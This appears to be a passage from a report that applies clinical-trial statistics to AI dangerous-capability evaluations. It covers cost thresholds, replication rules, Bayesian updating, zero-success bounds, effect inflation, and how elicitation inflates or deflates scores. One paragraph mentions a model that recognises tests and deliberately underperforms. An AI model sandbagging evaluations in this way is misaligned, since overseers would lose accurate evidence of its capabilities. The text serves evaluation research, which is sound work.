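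This change fits the cost threshold. After a run of reassuring trials, the next diabetes drug seemed less likely to harm the heart, so a large trial for every drug was harder to justify. AI developers can't rely on past safety findings as much, because they build each new model to do more than the last.

### Error rates that depend on the disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which error rates the FDA should accept if it weighed the harm from both mistakes. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which combines the probability of each state of the world with the harm from each mistake and picks the rule with the lowest expected harm.

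Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier working paper with the same title. They assume that a drug either works or only causes side effects, and give each possibility a 50% chance before the trial. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to the side effects, and rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo scored both harms from 0 to 1, using American data on deaths and disability. Side effects scored 0.07, prostate cancer 0.05 and pancreatic cancer 0.71. They also counted the harm of giving a useless drug to people in the trial, and the harm of delaying a good drug, which increases with the size of the trial. They then chose the trial size and significance level that minimised the total expected harm.

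The standard one-sided significance level of 2.5% was too strict for some diseases and too loose for others. Isakov and colleagues put the best level at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, where a useless drug harms patients much less than a missed cure does, and at 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the working paper, the best level was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes. The best trials were large, and almost all had more than 98% power. By the same method, a conventional trial with a 2.5% level and 85% power would be the best choice only for a mild disease with about 15,000 patients.

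Rearranging Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula shows that the FDA should approve a drug when the probability that it works exceeds the side-effect score divided by the sum of the two scores. This threshold is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%, for pancreatic cancer and about 58% for prostate cancer.

For the invented uplift trial, with one dangerous model in ten and M = 20F, the formula gives a best one-sided significance level of about 23%. At that level, the developer would restrict 23% of the harmless models and miss 7% of the dangerous ones. The average loss would be about 0.35F, less than half the loss at the conventional level.

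The exact levels are less reliable than the general pattern. When Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed a 60% prior probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works, instead of 50%, the best level rose from 27.9% to 51.2%. They also used the same side-effect score for every disease, although cancer drugs can be far more toxic than others.

The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) lists minimising the expected loss from wrong approvals and wrong refusals as one way to define a successful trial. It gives no values for the losses.

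### Objections to a low threshold

A low threshold produces many false alarms. Among models with a p of exactly 4.8%, about 20 in 21 are harmless, and at 1% about 100 in 101 are. Restricting harmless models deprives people of useful tools. OpenAI, for example, expected its limits on Astra to block defensive security work. After several false alarms, officials and staff may ignore the next alarm. Customers may also move to a developer that tests less carefully.

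These losses are real, and the formula should include them. If lost trust doubles F, the threshold for M = 20F rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. If customers would get the same capability from a rival, the restriction prevents less harm, so M is smaller. If half the harm would happen anyway and F also doubles, the threshold is about 17%. But the argument about rivals is weak when the restricted model is well ahead of the others, and a developer has a commercial reason to exaggerate it.

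The harm from a false alarm also depends on how long the restriction lasts. After a danger finding, the developer can restrict the model first, have another team repeat the evaluation, and lift the restriction if p falls below the threshold. After a safety finding, the repeat should come before release, because the developer may be unable to undo the harm or withdraw a published model. Restricting first only works if someone repeats the evaluation. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a study in which 52 of 63 suspected drug reactions, reported in medical journals in 1997, never received a detailed follow-up.

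People also disagree about how bad each mistake is. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company's shareholders do. They suggest that a panel of patients, perhaps joined later by doctors, companies and others, could estimate how much weight each mistake deserves, while the FDA kept the final decision. For AI models, a panel might include security experts, users and people with no stake in the developer.

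A panel could often agree on a decision even if its members still disagreed about how the two mistakes compare. If one member thinks M is 20F and another thinks it is 100F, they agree on restricting a model with a p of 15% and on releasing one with a p of 0.2%. They disagree only when p is between 1% and 4.8%. A developer that avoids the question and waits to restrict a model until danger is more likely than not is treating the two mistakes as equally bad. Many philosophers hold that values properly affect how much evidence a scientist should demand. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, propose using signal detection theory, a method for setting a cut-off when signal and noise overlap, to work out how much evidence to demand.

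The hardest objection is that if missing a dangerous capability is bad enough, any restriction is justified. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, release is justified only when the probability that the model has the capability is below about one in a million, and no evaluation could bring it that low. Suppose the probability starts at 10% and weak elicitation would hide a real capability one time in five. If the developer keeps repeating the evaluation with the same elicitation and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2% and stays there. That is low enough for release if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 100 times as bad.

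In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) come close to accepting this consequence. They propose that regulators halt development if an evaluation reveals danger or if a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind a safety finding, such as adequate elicitation. They also think many of these assumptions cannot yet be well justified, so their rule could stop much of the work on advanced models.

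M is an average, not the worst case. If the worst outcome would do 10,000F of harm, and releasing a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing it, that outcome adds 100F to M. Anyone who proposes a much larger figure should explain, with a threat model, who would cause the harm and how the restriction would stop them. The same goes for F, because restricting a model that could speed up medical research may also lead to deaths.

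Drug regulators limit the argument in another way, by setting a minimum standard of evidence even when the possible harm is death. Under the FDA's labelling rules, the list of patients who must not take a drug should rest on "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities". In the diabetes guidance, the agency required companies to rule out a specified increase in risk, not to prove zero risk. Before testing begins, an AI developer or regulator could likewise set a maximum value for M and a tolerable level of uplift. Both choices would be partly arbitrary, but without them the decision would depend mostly on whoever proposed the largest M.

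## Calculating what a second evaluation changes

A developer that has chosen a cost threshold must also calculate how much each result changes the probability that a model is dangerous. A second evaluation may change it a lot or hardly at all. The standard calculations assume that the evaluations err independently, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. Real evaluations often break this assumption, and a second result then provides less evidence than the calculations suggest.

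### Two trials, or one trial with a stricter test

In Prasad and Makary's calculation, a second trial cuts the chance that a useless drug passes from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. The second figure is the product of the two trials' one-sided significance levels, 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625. Multiplying them is correct only if the trials' errors are independent.

Requiring two successful trials also makes it more likely that a drug that works will be rejected. If each trial has 90% power, both succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the chance of missing a real effect rises from 10% to 19%. If each has 80% power, that chance rises from 20% to 36%.

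A single trial can match both the 0.000625 and the 81%, and it needs fewer participants. Suppose the true effect is δ and the trial estimates it with a standard error of s. Dividing the estimate by s gives a test statistic that varies around δ/s with a standard deviation of 1. The result is significant if the statistic exceeds z_α, a cut-off that a useless drug exceeds with probability α. To detect the effect with probability 1 − β, the trial has to be large enough that δ/s lies above the cut-off by a further margin, z_β:

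δ/s = z_α + z_β.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so the number needed is proportional to (z_α + z_β)². This gives:

- for each of two trials, with α = 0.025 and 90% power, (1.960 + 1.282)² = 10.5, or 21.0 for the pair;
- for one trial, with α = 0.000625 and 81% power, (3.227 + 0.878)² = 16.9.

Since 16.9/21.0 is about 0.80, the single trial needs about 20% fewer participants than two trials combined. Berry Consultants' *The Rumored Shift to a One-Trial Standard for FDA Substantial Evidence* (2026) gives the same saving. For an AI model that raises novices' success rate from 20% to 40%, two uplift trials would need about 436 people in total and the single trial about 352. A single trial with all 436 people would have about 91% power.

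The single trial is more efficient because it analyzes all the data together. A drug fails the two-trial rule if one trial is overwhelmingly positive and the other just misses significance, even when the combined evidence is strong.

The saving depends on holding the single trial to the stricter significance level. A regulator that accepts one trial at 0.025 lets through 40 times as many ineffective drugs as one that requires two such trials, and Berry Consultants warn against relaxing the standard in this way.

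The stricter level also protects only against chance, not against a design flaw that affects all 352 participants. Berry Consultants stress that a single trial loses breadth, since two trials can cover different populations, countries and background treatments. But they see little value in splitting one trial into two identical halves.

### When only one of the effects is real

*Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (Held, 2023) distinguishes two error rates. The overall error rate is the chance that a drug passes when it has no effect in either trial, which is 0.000625 under the two-trial rule. The partial error rate is the chance that it passes when it has an effect in only one trial, and this can be as high as 0.025. For example, if the trial with the real effect has 90% power, the drug passes about 2.2% of the time (0.9 × 0.025).

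An effect might be real in only one trial because the drug works in one group of patients and not in another. Bias in one trial creates much the same situation. If the markers in a developer's uplift trial know which novices used the model and score them generously, the trial will probably find an effect even if the model is useless. Only the second trial then protects against a false alarm. The figure of 6 in 10,000 applies only if both trials are sound.

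Pooling the two trials into one average gives even less protection, because a very strong first result can outweigh a second that found nothing. *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value* (Micheloud, Balabdaoui and Held, 2023) discusses the conditional error rate, which is the chance that a replication wrongly confirms a particular original result. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* (Held, Pawel and Micheloud, 2024) calculates this rate for an original study with a one-sided p-value of 0.0001 and a replication of the same size in which there is no effect. The rate is 2.5% under the two-trial rule and 19.9% if the researchers pool the studies and test the average at the 0.000625 level.

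The methods can also give different answers about real drugs. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (Pawel, Roos and Held, 2025) uses the two RESPIRE trials of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for a chronic lung disease. The one-sided p-values were 0.004 and 0.144, so the drug failed the two-trial rule, which requires both trials to be significant. Yet the pooled estimate was a 28% reduction in the event rate, with a 95% interval from 8% to 44%, which excludes zero. A 95% interval is a much weaker test than the two-trial rule. When Pawel and colleagues widened the interval to match the rule's overall error rate, it included zero.

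Held recommends Edgington's method, proposed in 1972, which lies between pooling and the two-trial rule. It adds the two one-sided p-values, and success requires a sum of at most 0.035. This cut-off gives the method the same false-positive rate as the two-trial rule when neither effect is real. In that case, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the pair is a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The two-trial rule accepts points in a square in one corner, with an area of 0.025². Edgington's method accepts points in a triangle in the same corner, where the sum is at most b. The triangle's area is b²/2, and setting this equal to 0.025² gives b = √2 × 0.025, or about 0.035.

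Two p-values of 0.024 pass the two-trial rule but fail Edgington's method, because their sum of 0.048 exceeds its limit of 0.035. P-values of 0.026 and 0.001 are stronger evidence together, yet they fail the two-trial rule. They pass Edgington's method with a sum of 0.027. The limit on the sum also means that a very low p-value in one study cannot make up for one above 0.035 in the other.

In Held's simulations, two trials with 90% power each succeeded 84% of the time under Edgington's method, against 81% under the two-trial rule. A company could therefore use about 6% fewer participants for the same chance of success. But the partial error rate rose from 2.2% to 3.0% when the trial with the real effect had 90% power. Regulators already tolerate something similar. Of 210 drugs that the FDA approved from 2018 to 2021, 21 had missed a main goal in a pivotal trial, according to a study Held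 cites.

Held and colleagues also propose a version for replications that gives the second p-value double weight, requiring p₁ + 2p₂ ≤ 0.05. They intend it for cases where the original study may be biased. It seems a reasonable fit for AI evaluations, because the developer usually runs the first study and has a stake in its result.

Adding a third trial and counting any two successes at 0.025 roughly triples the overall error rate. Tightening the level for each trial to 0.0145 restores the overall rate, but Held found that the two-of-three rule was still met nearly half the time when one trial had no real effect and the other two were well powered. Under such a rule, a developer's own two trials could decide the result even if the only independent trial found no effect. Edgington's method for three trials requires the p-values to add up to at most 0.16, so any trial with a p-value above 0.16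 rules out success.

These rules all guard against false positives, which in a test for danger are false alarms. To guard against missing a dangerous model, a developer can apply the same rules to trials that try to rule out a 10-point rise. If each trial is large enough to have an 80% chance of clearing a model that gives no help, two trials will both clear that model 64% of the time. They will both clear a model exactly at the threshold only about 6 times in 10,000. However, more than a third of harmless models will fail to get clearance.

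### Starting from a prior probability

The probability that a finding is true depends on the study's power, its significance level and how likely the claim was before the study, as Ioannidis (2005) explained in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the calculation to several studies. If R is the prior odds that the effect is real, and r independent studies all reach significance, then

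probability that the effect is real = R(1 − β)^r / [R(1 − β)^r + α^r].

Suppose one model in ten has the dangerous capability, so R is 1/9, and each trial has 80% power. Among 1,000 models, one trial flags on average 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 22.5 of the 900 harmless ones, so a danger finding is right 78% of the time (80/102.5). Two trials both flag on average 64 of the dangerous models and about 0.6 of the harmless ones, so two danger findings are right about 99% of the time.

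The value of the second trial depends heavily on the prior and the power:

| Prior probability | Power of each trial | Right after one significant result | Right after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 24% | 91% |
| 10% | 20% | 47% | 88% |
| 10% | 80% | 78% | 99% |
| 50% | 80% | 97% | 99.9% |

If the danger seemed unlikely beforehand, a second positive trial turns a probable fluke into a credible finding. If it seemed as likely as not, most of the increase in confidence comes from the first positive trial. Moonesinghe and colleagues add that replication does not make up for low statistical power, and that their formula leaves out bias and selective reporting.

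The number of studies researchers ran to get their positive results also matters. With prior odds of 1 to 10, 80% power and a significance level of 0.05, if at least one of ten studies is significant, the effect is real only about 20% of the time. If at least three of the ten are significant, that rises to 90%, according to Moonesinghe and colleagues. Anyone reading a single alarming or reassuring result therefore needs to know how many other evaluations the same people ran.

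Raising the probability of danger from 78% to 99% may not change an AI developer's decision. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the first danger finding had already taken the model past the 4.8% threshold for restricting it. A second trial that found no significant effect would not reverse the decision either, because the probability would fall only to 42%. The positive result carries more weight than the negative one because a harmless model produces a danger finding only one time in 40, while a trial with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five.

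### Requiring both results or acting on either

Many evaluations have no control group or p-value and only report whether the model passed a test. The accuracy of such a test is measured by its sensitivity (the share of dangerous models it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless models it clears).

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives formulas for combining two medical tests. Suppose two AI evaluations each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent. If the developer restricts a model only when both are positive, it catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous models. It wrongly restricts 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmless ones, so specificity rises to 99%. If it restricts a model when either is positive, it misses only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous models, so sensitivity rises to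 96%. But a harmless model has to pass both evaluations, so specificity falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

The developer can save effort by running the evaluations one after the other. Under the both-positive rule, it needs the second evaluation only if the first is positive. Under the either-positive rule, it needs the second only if the first is negative. The accuracy does not change. With one dangerous model in ten and a miss 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the rules compare as follows:

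| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average harm per model | Evaluations per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 80% | 90% | 0.49F | 1 |
| Restrict if both are positive | 64% | 99% | 0.73F | 1.17 |
| Restrict if either is positive | 96% | 81% | 0.25F | 1.83 |

(F is the harm from one false alarm.)

The both-positive rule requires few second evaluations because most models are harmless and need only one. The AI Security Institute's tiered testing also limits the number of evaluations, but it shares the rule's weakness. If later tests can overturn earlier ones, each extra tier removes some false alarms and adds some misses. The either-positive rule needs over 50% more evaluations than the both-positive rule, and most of the extra ones are on models that have just passed.

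The 80% and 90% figures are invented, and a real evaluation's sensitivity varies. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model of such testing in which sensitivity depends on how dangerous the AI system is. A test that reliably flags a system far above the threshold may often miss one just over it.

### Reading a sequence of results

The effect of several results is easiest to calculate using odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1/9. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, a dangerous model is eight times as likely as a harmless one to give a positive result (0.8/0.1), so each positive multiplies the odds by 8. Each negative multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. One positive result raises the odds from 1/9 to 8/9, a probability of 8/17, or 47%.

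The last two columns show the cheaper decision at the 4.8% threshold and at the 1% threshold, which applies if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm:

| Results | Probability of danger | Decision at 4.8% | Decision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | restrict | restrict |
| Positive | 47% | restrict | restrict |
| Positive, positive | 88% | restrict | restrict |
| Positive, negative | 16.5% | restrict | restrict |
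| Positive, negative, negative | 4.2% | release | restrict |
| Negative | 2.4% | release | restrict |
| Negative, negative | 0.5% | release | release |

A developer in this position should restrict the model after the first positive result, because the probability that it is dangerous is already above both thresholds. It should keep the restriction after one failed replication, because that probability is still 16.5%, well above 4.8%. Releasing the model would take two negative results after the positive at the 4.8% threshold, and three at the 1% threshold. A model with no positive results needs one negative at the 4.8% threshold and two at the 1% threshold.

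The both-positive and either-positive rules differ only when the evaluations disagree, so the row with one positive and one negative also determines which rule is better. At a 16.5% probability that the model has the capability, restricting the model does less expected harm if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. Below that ratio, the developer should require both evaluations to be positive before restricting it.

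Someone who starts from a different prior will need a different number of results:

| Prior probability | After one positive | Negatives needed to fall below 4.8% | Negatives needed to fall below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 47% | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 77% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 89% | 2 | 4 |

In every row, one positive result is enough to restrict the model, but the number of negative results needed before release depends on the prior. Requiring the same number of negative results for every model would therefore be too strict for a minor update to a model that has tested safe, and too lax for a model much more capable than its predecessor.

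### What zero successes can show

In many evaluations the model attempts a dangerous task repeatedly and never succeeds. The rule of three turns this into a limit on its true success rate. If the model succeeds at a rate q on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − q)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of q at which this chance is 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

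The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the limit as 13.9% after 20 failures in a row and 5.8% after 50. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

These limits are less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. A model with a 5.8% success rate has a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row, so it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 50 attempts. For any n, observing n straight failures cannot rule out a model that would probably succeed at least once in n more attempts.

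A run of failures lowers the probability of danger slowly if a dangerous model would rarely succeed. Suppose the prior is 10% and a dangerous model would succeed on 1% of attempts. After 50 failures, the probability of danger is still 6.3%. The developer would need 80 failures to get below the 4.8% threshold and 240 to get below 1%. If a dangerous model would succeed on only 0.1% of attempts, getting below 1% would take about 2,400. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that, for any limit on the number of trials, a clean result cannot be informative evidence of safety when the rate of harm is below a certain level.

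The rule of three comes from medicine, where drug-safety staff use it to put an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no one in a trial suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers also to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For AI models, this largely means asking how well the evaluators elicited the capability, because failures with poor prompts put an upper limit only on the success rate with poor prompts.

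Developers' reports often omit the number of independent trials, which the rule requires. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts allowed at each, and Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts is a number of independent trials, and a "0%" reported without a number of attempts gives no limit.

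If a model fails all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, treating these as 300 independent trials gives an upper limit of 1% on its success rate per attempt. But attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason. Counting each task as one trial gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of similar tasks that the model could solve within 30 attempts. Tasks with several steps need further assumptions about how the steps relate, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that changing these assumptions can substantially change how many attempts an evaluator can certify as safe.

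### When the errors are not independent

Repeated medical tests show how misleading it can be to assume that errors are independent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,309 patients who had the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers and cleared 90.1% of the patients without cancer. If the two tests' errors were independent, treating a positive result on either test as positive should have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99% and lowered specificity to 81.1%.

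Sensitivity actually stayed at 90%, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Specificity was 86.4%, higher than predicted, because many of the two tests' false alarms were in the same patients. With only ten cancers, the sensitivity figure is very uncertain, but the errors were clearly related among the patients without cancer.

AI evaluations can share errors in the same way, for example if both teams use the same weak elicitation. A model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms is a harder case. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that if the model follows one such strategy in every test, adding more sources of evidence cannot overcome it.

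When Fanshawe and colleagues calculated what they would have predicted from the first test alone, they tried several levels of correlation between the two results. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that the second test always repeats the first. For two evaluations with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a 10% prior and the same correlation among dangerous and harmless models, two negatives leave these probabilities of danger:

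| Correlation | Probability of danger after two negatives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.75 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.4% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second negative lowers the probability from 2.4% to only 1.5%, and two positives raise it to 59% instead of 88%. The correlation makes no difference to a developer with a 4.8% threshold, which could release the model after one negative and restrict it after one positive. With a 1% threshold, two negatives justify release only if the correlation is below about 0.22. Above that, the developer would do better to change how it runs the second evaluation than to make it larger.

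## Correcting the inflated effects of single studies

A small trial that finds a significant effect has usually overestimated it. A team that uses that estimate to set the size of a repeat trial will therefore recruit too few people, and may wrongly conclude that the effect does not exist.

### Why significant results exaggerate

A trial's estimate is the true effect plus an error due to chance. If the effect and the trial are both small, the estimate reaches significance only when the error is large and in the same direction as the effect. Anyone who looks only at significant results therefore sees mostly overestimates. Statisticians call this effect inflation, or the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item.

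Suppose that in the invented uplift trial, with 50 novices in each arm, the true success rates are 20% without the model and 30% with it. The true effect is 10 percentage points, and the standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) = 0.086, or 8.6 points.

A significant estimate from this trial has to exceed 1.96 × 8.6 = 16.9 points, which is 1.7 times the true effect, so it cannot be accurate. The trial's power is about 21%, so it produces a significant overestimate about one time in five.

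The average significant estimate is higher still. The cut-off of 16.9 points lies 0.80 standard errors above the true effect, where the standard normal curve has a height of 0.290. The average of the estimates beyond the cut-off is

10 + 8.6 × 0.290/0.213 = 21.7 points,

or about 2.2 times the truth. The trials that miss significance average about 7 points. All the trials together average 10, so the distortion comes entirely from selecting the significant ones.

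A larger sample lets the trial reach significance without so much luck:

| People in each arm | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 16.9 points | 21.7 points | 2.2 times |
| 100 | 38% | 11.9 points | 16.1 points | 1.6 times |
| 200 | 64% | 8.4 points | 12.5 points | 1.25 times |
| 290 | 80% | 7.0 points | 11.3 points | 1.1 times |
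| 500 | 96% | 5.3 points | 10.3 points | 1.03 times |

Suppose the small trial reports an effect of 20 points, and a second team recruits about 82 people per arm to have 80% power to detect an effect that large. If the true effect is 10 points, the second trial has only about a 32% chance of reaching significance, so about two times in three it would appear to refute a real effect.

A developer that acts only on statistically significant findings of danger selects for trials that overestimated the danger, even if nobody hides any results.

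### How large the inflation is in practice

The best measurements come from medicine. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (2023), van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues took the main result of each of 23,551 trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a leading collection of medical evidence, and divided each estimate by its standard error to get a z statistic. Chance alone would give these statistics a standard deviation of 1. The actual spread was much wider. The excess must come from real effects, so van Zwet and colleagues could use it to estimate how large those effects typically were compared with the noise.

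They estimate that the median trial had only 13% power to detect its true effect, and that just 12% of trials reached 80%. Researchers may have planned the trials properly for the benefits they hoped for, but most treatments turned out to do less. The inflation depends on the p-value:

| Two-sided p-value | Median overestimate | Chance the direction is right | Chance an exact repeat is significant in the same direction |
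|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.67 times | 79% | 15% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 times | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 times | 95% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 1.41 times | 98% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 times | 99% | 58% |
| below 0.001 | 1.16 times | almost 100% | 86% |

A quarter of the trials with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 overestimated the effect at least 2.8-fold, though nearly all of them had the direction right. A result in this range is usually good evidence that a treatment has an effect but poor evidence of its size. Inflation also affects results that just miss significance. Small real effects are more common than large ones, so a fairly large estimate is more often a small effect exaggerated by chance than a larger effect understated by chance.

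These figures could be too low if many null results never reached the database, because the remaining trials would then look more powerful than they were. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed the same data and found them consistent with some, but limited, publication bias.

The FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes drugs, vaccines and devices that looked promising in phase 2 trials, which are usually small, but not in larger phase 3 trials. Phase 3 failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. A small study of lithium for the nerve disease ALS was especially misleading. Among its 44 patients, followed for 15 months, everyone who took lithium with the standard drug survived, while 30% of those on the standard drug alone died. In a later trial of over 200 patients, 50% of the lithium group were alive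 at the end, against 59% on placebo. The cancer drug iniparib improved survival in a trial of 123 women with breast cancer, but in a larger trial of 519 patients, median survival was 11.8 months with the drug and 11.1 months without it.

The FDA chose these cases from a larger pool to illustrate how phase 2 trials can mislead, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Many of them involve more than an inflated effect. Torcetrapib did improve cholesterol, as the early trials had found, but patients taking it had 25% more major cardiac events, so a larger phase 2 trial measuring cholesterol would have been just as misleading.

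Social scientists have tested inflation more directly by repeating published studies. The Open Science Collaboration published the best-known early attempt, in psychology, in 2015. Held and colleagues note that in this and several later projects, studies with smaller original p-values were more likely to replicate, as one would expect from the medical figures.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, is the largest recent replication effort. It was part of a US defence research programme called SCORE and covers 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The replications were large, with a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. They were significant in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the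 replications.

This drop is steeper than the typical overestimate in the Cochrane trials, which suggests that luck was not the only cause. Researchers also inflate effects when they try several analyses and report the best one, which preregistration is meant to prevent. The project also selected only positive claims, which by itself makes some decline likely. But in a subsample of 200 papers, 89.6% of all outcomes were significant, so most of the selection had probably happened before the project began.

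### Shrinking an estimate

If past estimates were too large by a predictable amount, a reader can correct a new one. Shrinkage does this by moving the estimate towards zero according to how much of it is likely to be noise. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) uses the distribution of past trials as a prior and calculates the average true effect among trials with the same z statistic. The correction is large for an estimate near the edge of significance and very small for one many standard errors from zero.

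The invented trial with 20 successes against 10 gave an estimate of 20 points, with a standard error of 8.9 and a z of 2.24. Using the Cochrane distribution as the prior shrinks the estimate to about 66% of its original size, or about 13 points. The chance that the true effect exceeds the developer's 10-point threshold is then about 62%, compared with 87% if the trial is taken at face value.

How much an estimate shrinks depends on which past studies supply the prior. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) fitted the method to 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, which test treatments that have already shown promise. With a prior based on those trials, the 20 points would shrink only to about 17.

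Uplift trials are too few to form a reference collection of their own, but a novice working with an AI model is not much like a patient taking a drug, so the medical prior is best used as a rough check. Even within medicine, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expected resistance from statisticians who would not treat a new trial as just another member of a database of thousands. Gelman's *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023) quotes the opposing view that it is "kind of irresponsible" to ignore all those earlier trials. An uncorrected estimate also relies on a prior, one in which enormous effects are as likely as small ones, and that is harder to defend than 13 or 17 points.

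### How AI evaluations overstate a capability

AI evaluators can also inflate a score by choosing the best prompt. Suppose a model solves each of 50 tasks 30% of the time, whichever prompt it gets, and a developer tries ten prompts. The best of the ten will score about 40% on average. If the developer runs that prompt again, the score will fall back to about 30%. Computing the final score on fresh tasks, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) already does, removes this inflation.

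Counting only the best of several attempts also raises scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists how developers score their cybersecurity tests. On one set of hacking exercises, OpenAI runs the model 16 times and reports whether it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI allows 16 attempts on another set, and Anthropic allows eight on a test of attacks on financial contracts. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 12 about 72% of the time.

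*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), let models submit more than one answer to the same question. Counting the best submission instead of the first raised scores by a factor of 1.11 to 1.71, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points without that feedback. On a medical benchmark, models without feedback often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

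The best result from many attempts can exaggerate the danger, depending on the threat model. An attacker can run an exploit and see at once whether it works, so the best of 12 attempts may be a fair measure of what the attacker could do. A novice following a laboratory protocol may wait days for a result and be unable to tell which of 12 answers to trust. The success rate on a single attempt is a better estimate of how much the model helps that novice.

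A developer can also choose to present the task with the most striking result. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it showcased old, subtle flaws the model had found in heavily tested software. Epoch AI compared the announcement with all the public evidence it could find. About fifteen benchmarks supported a real jump in writing exploits, roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the showcased flaws. In curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The showcase was therefore a good guide to the model's skill at writing exploits, but not to how much it had advanced at finding flaws.

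### How they understate it

Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes scores too low. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did about as well as its predecessor o3 on hacking tests and could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. Within days, de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported much better results from the same model. Their company, XBOW, had built it into a system with specialised tools, several cooperating agents and a central coordinator. On XBOW's own benchmark, the success rate rose from 55% with a mix of older models to 79% with GPT-5.

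XBOW's result gives reason to doubt that OpenAI's scores show what a well-equipped attacker could do. It does not refute the scores themselves, because XBOW sells this system and used different tasks from OpenAI's. OpenAI had itself warned that its results were probably "lower bounds on model capability".

AISI has cleaner evidence, because it gave the same models more computing effort on the same tasks. It measures effort in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million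 tokens.

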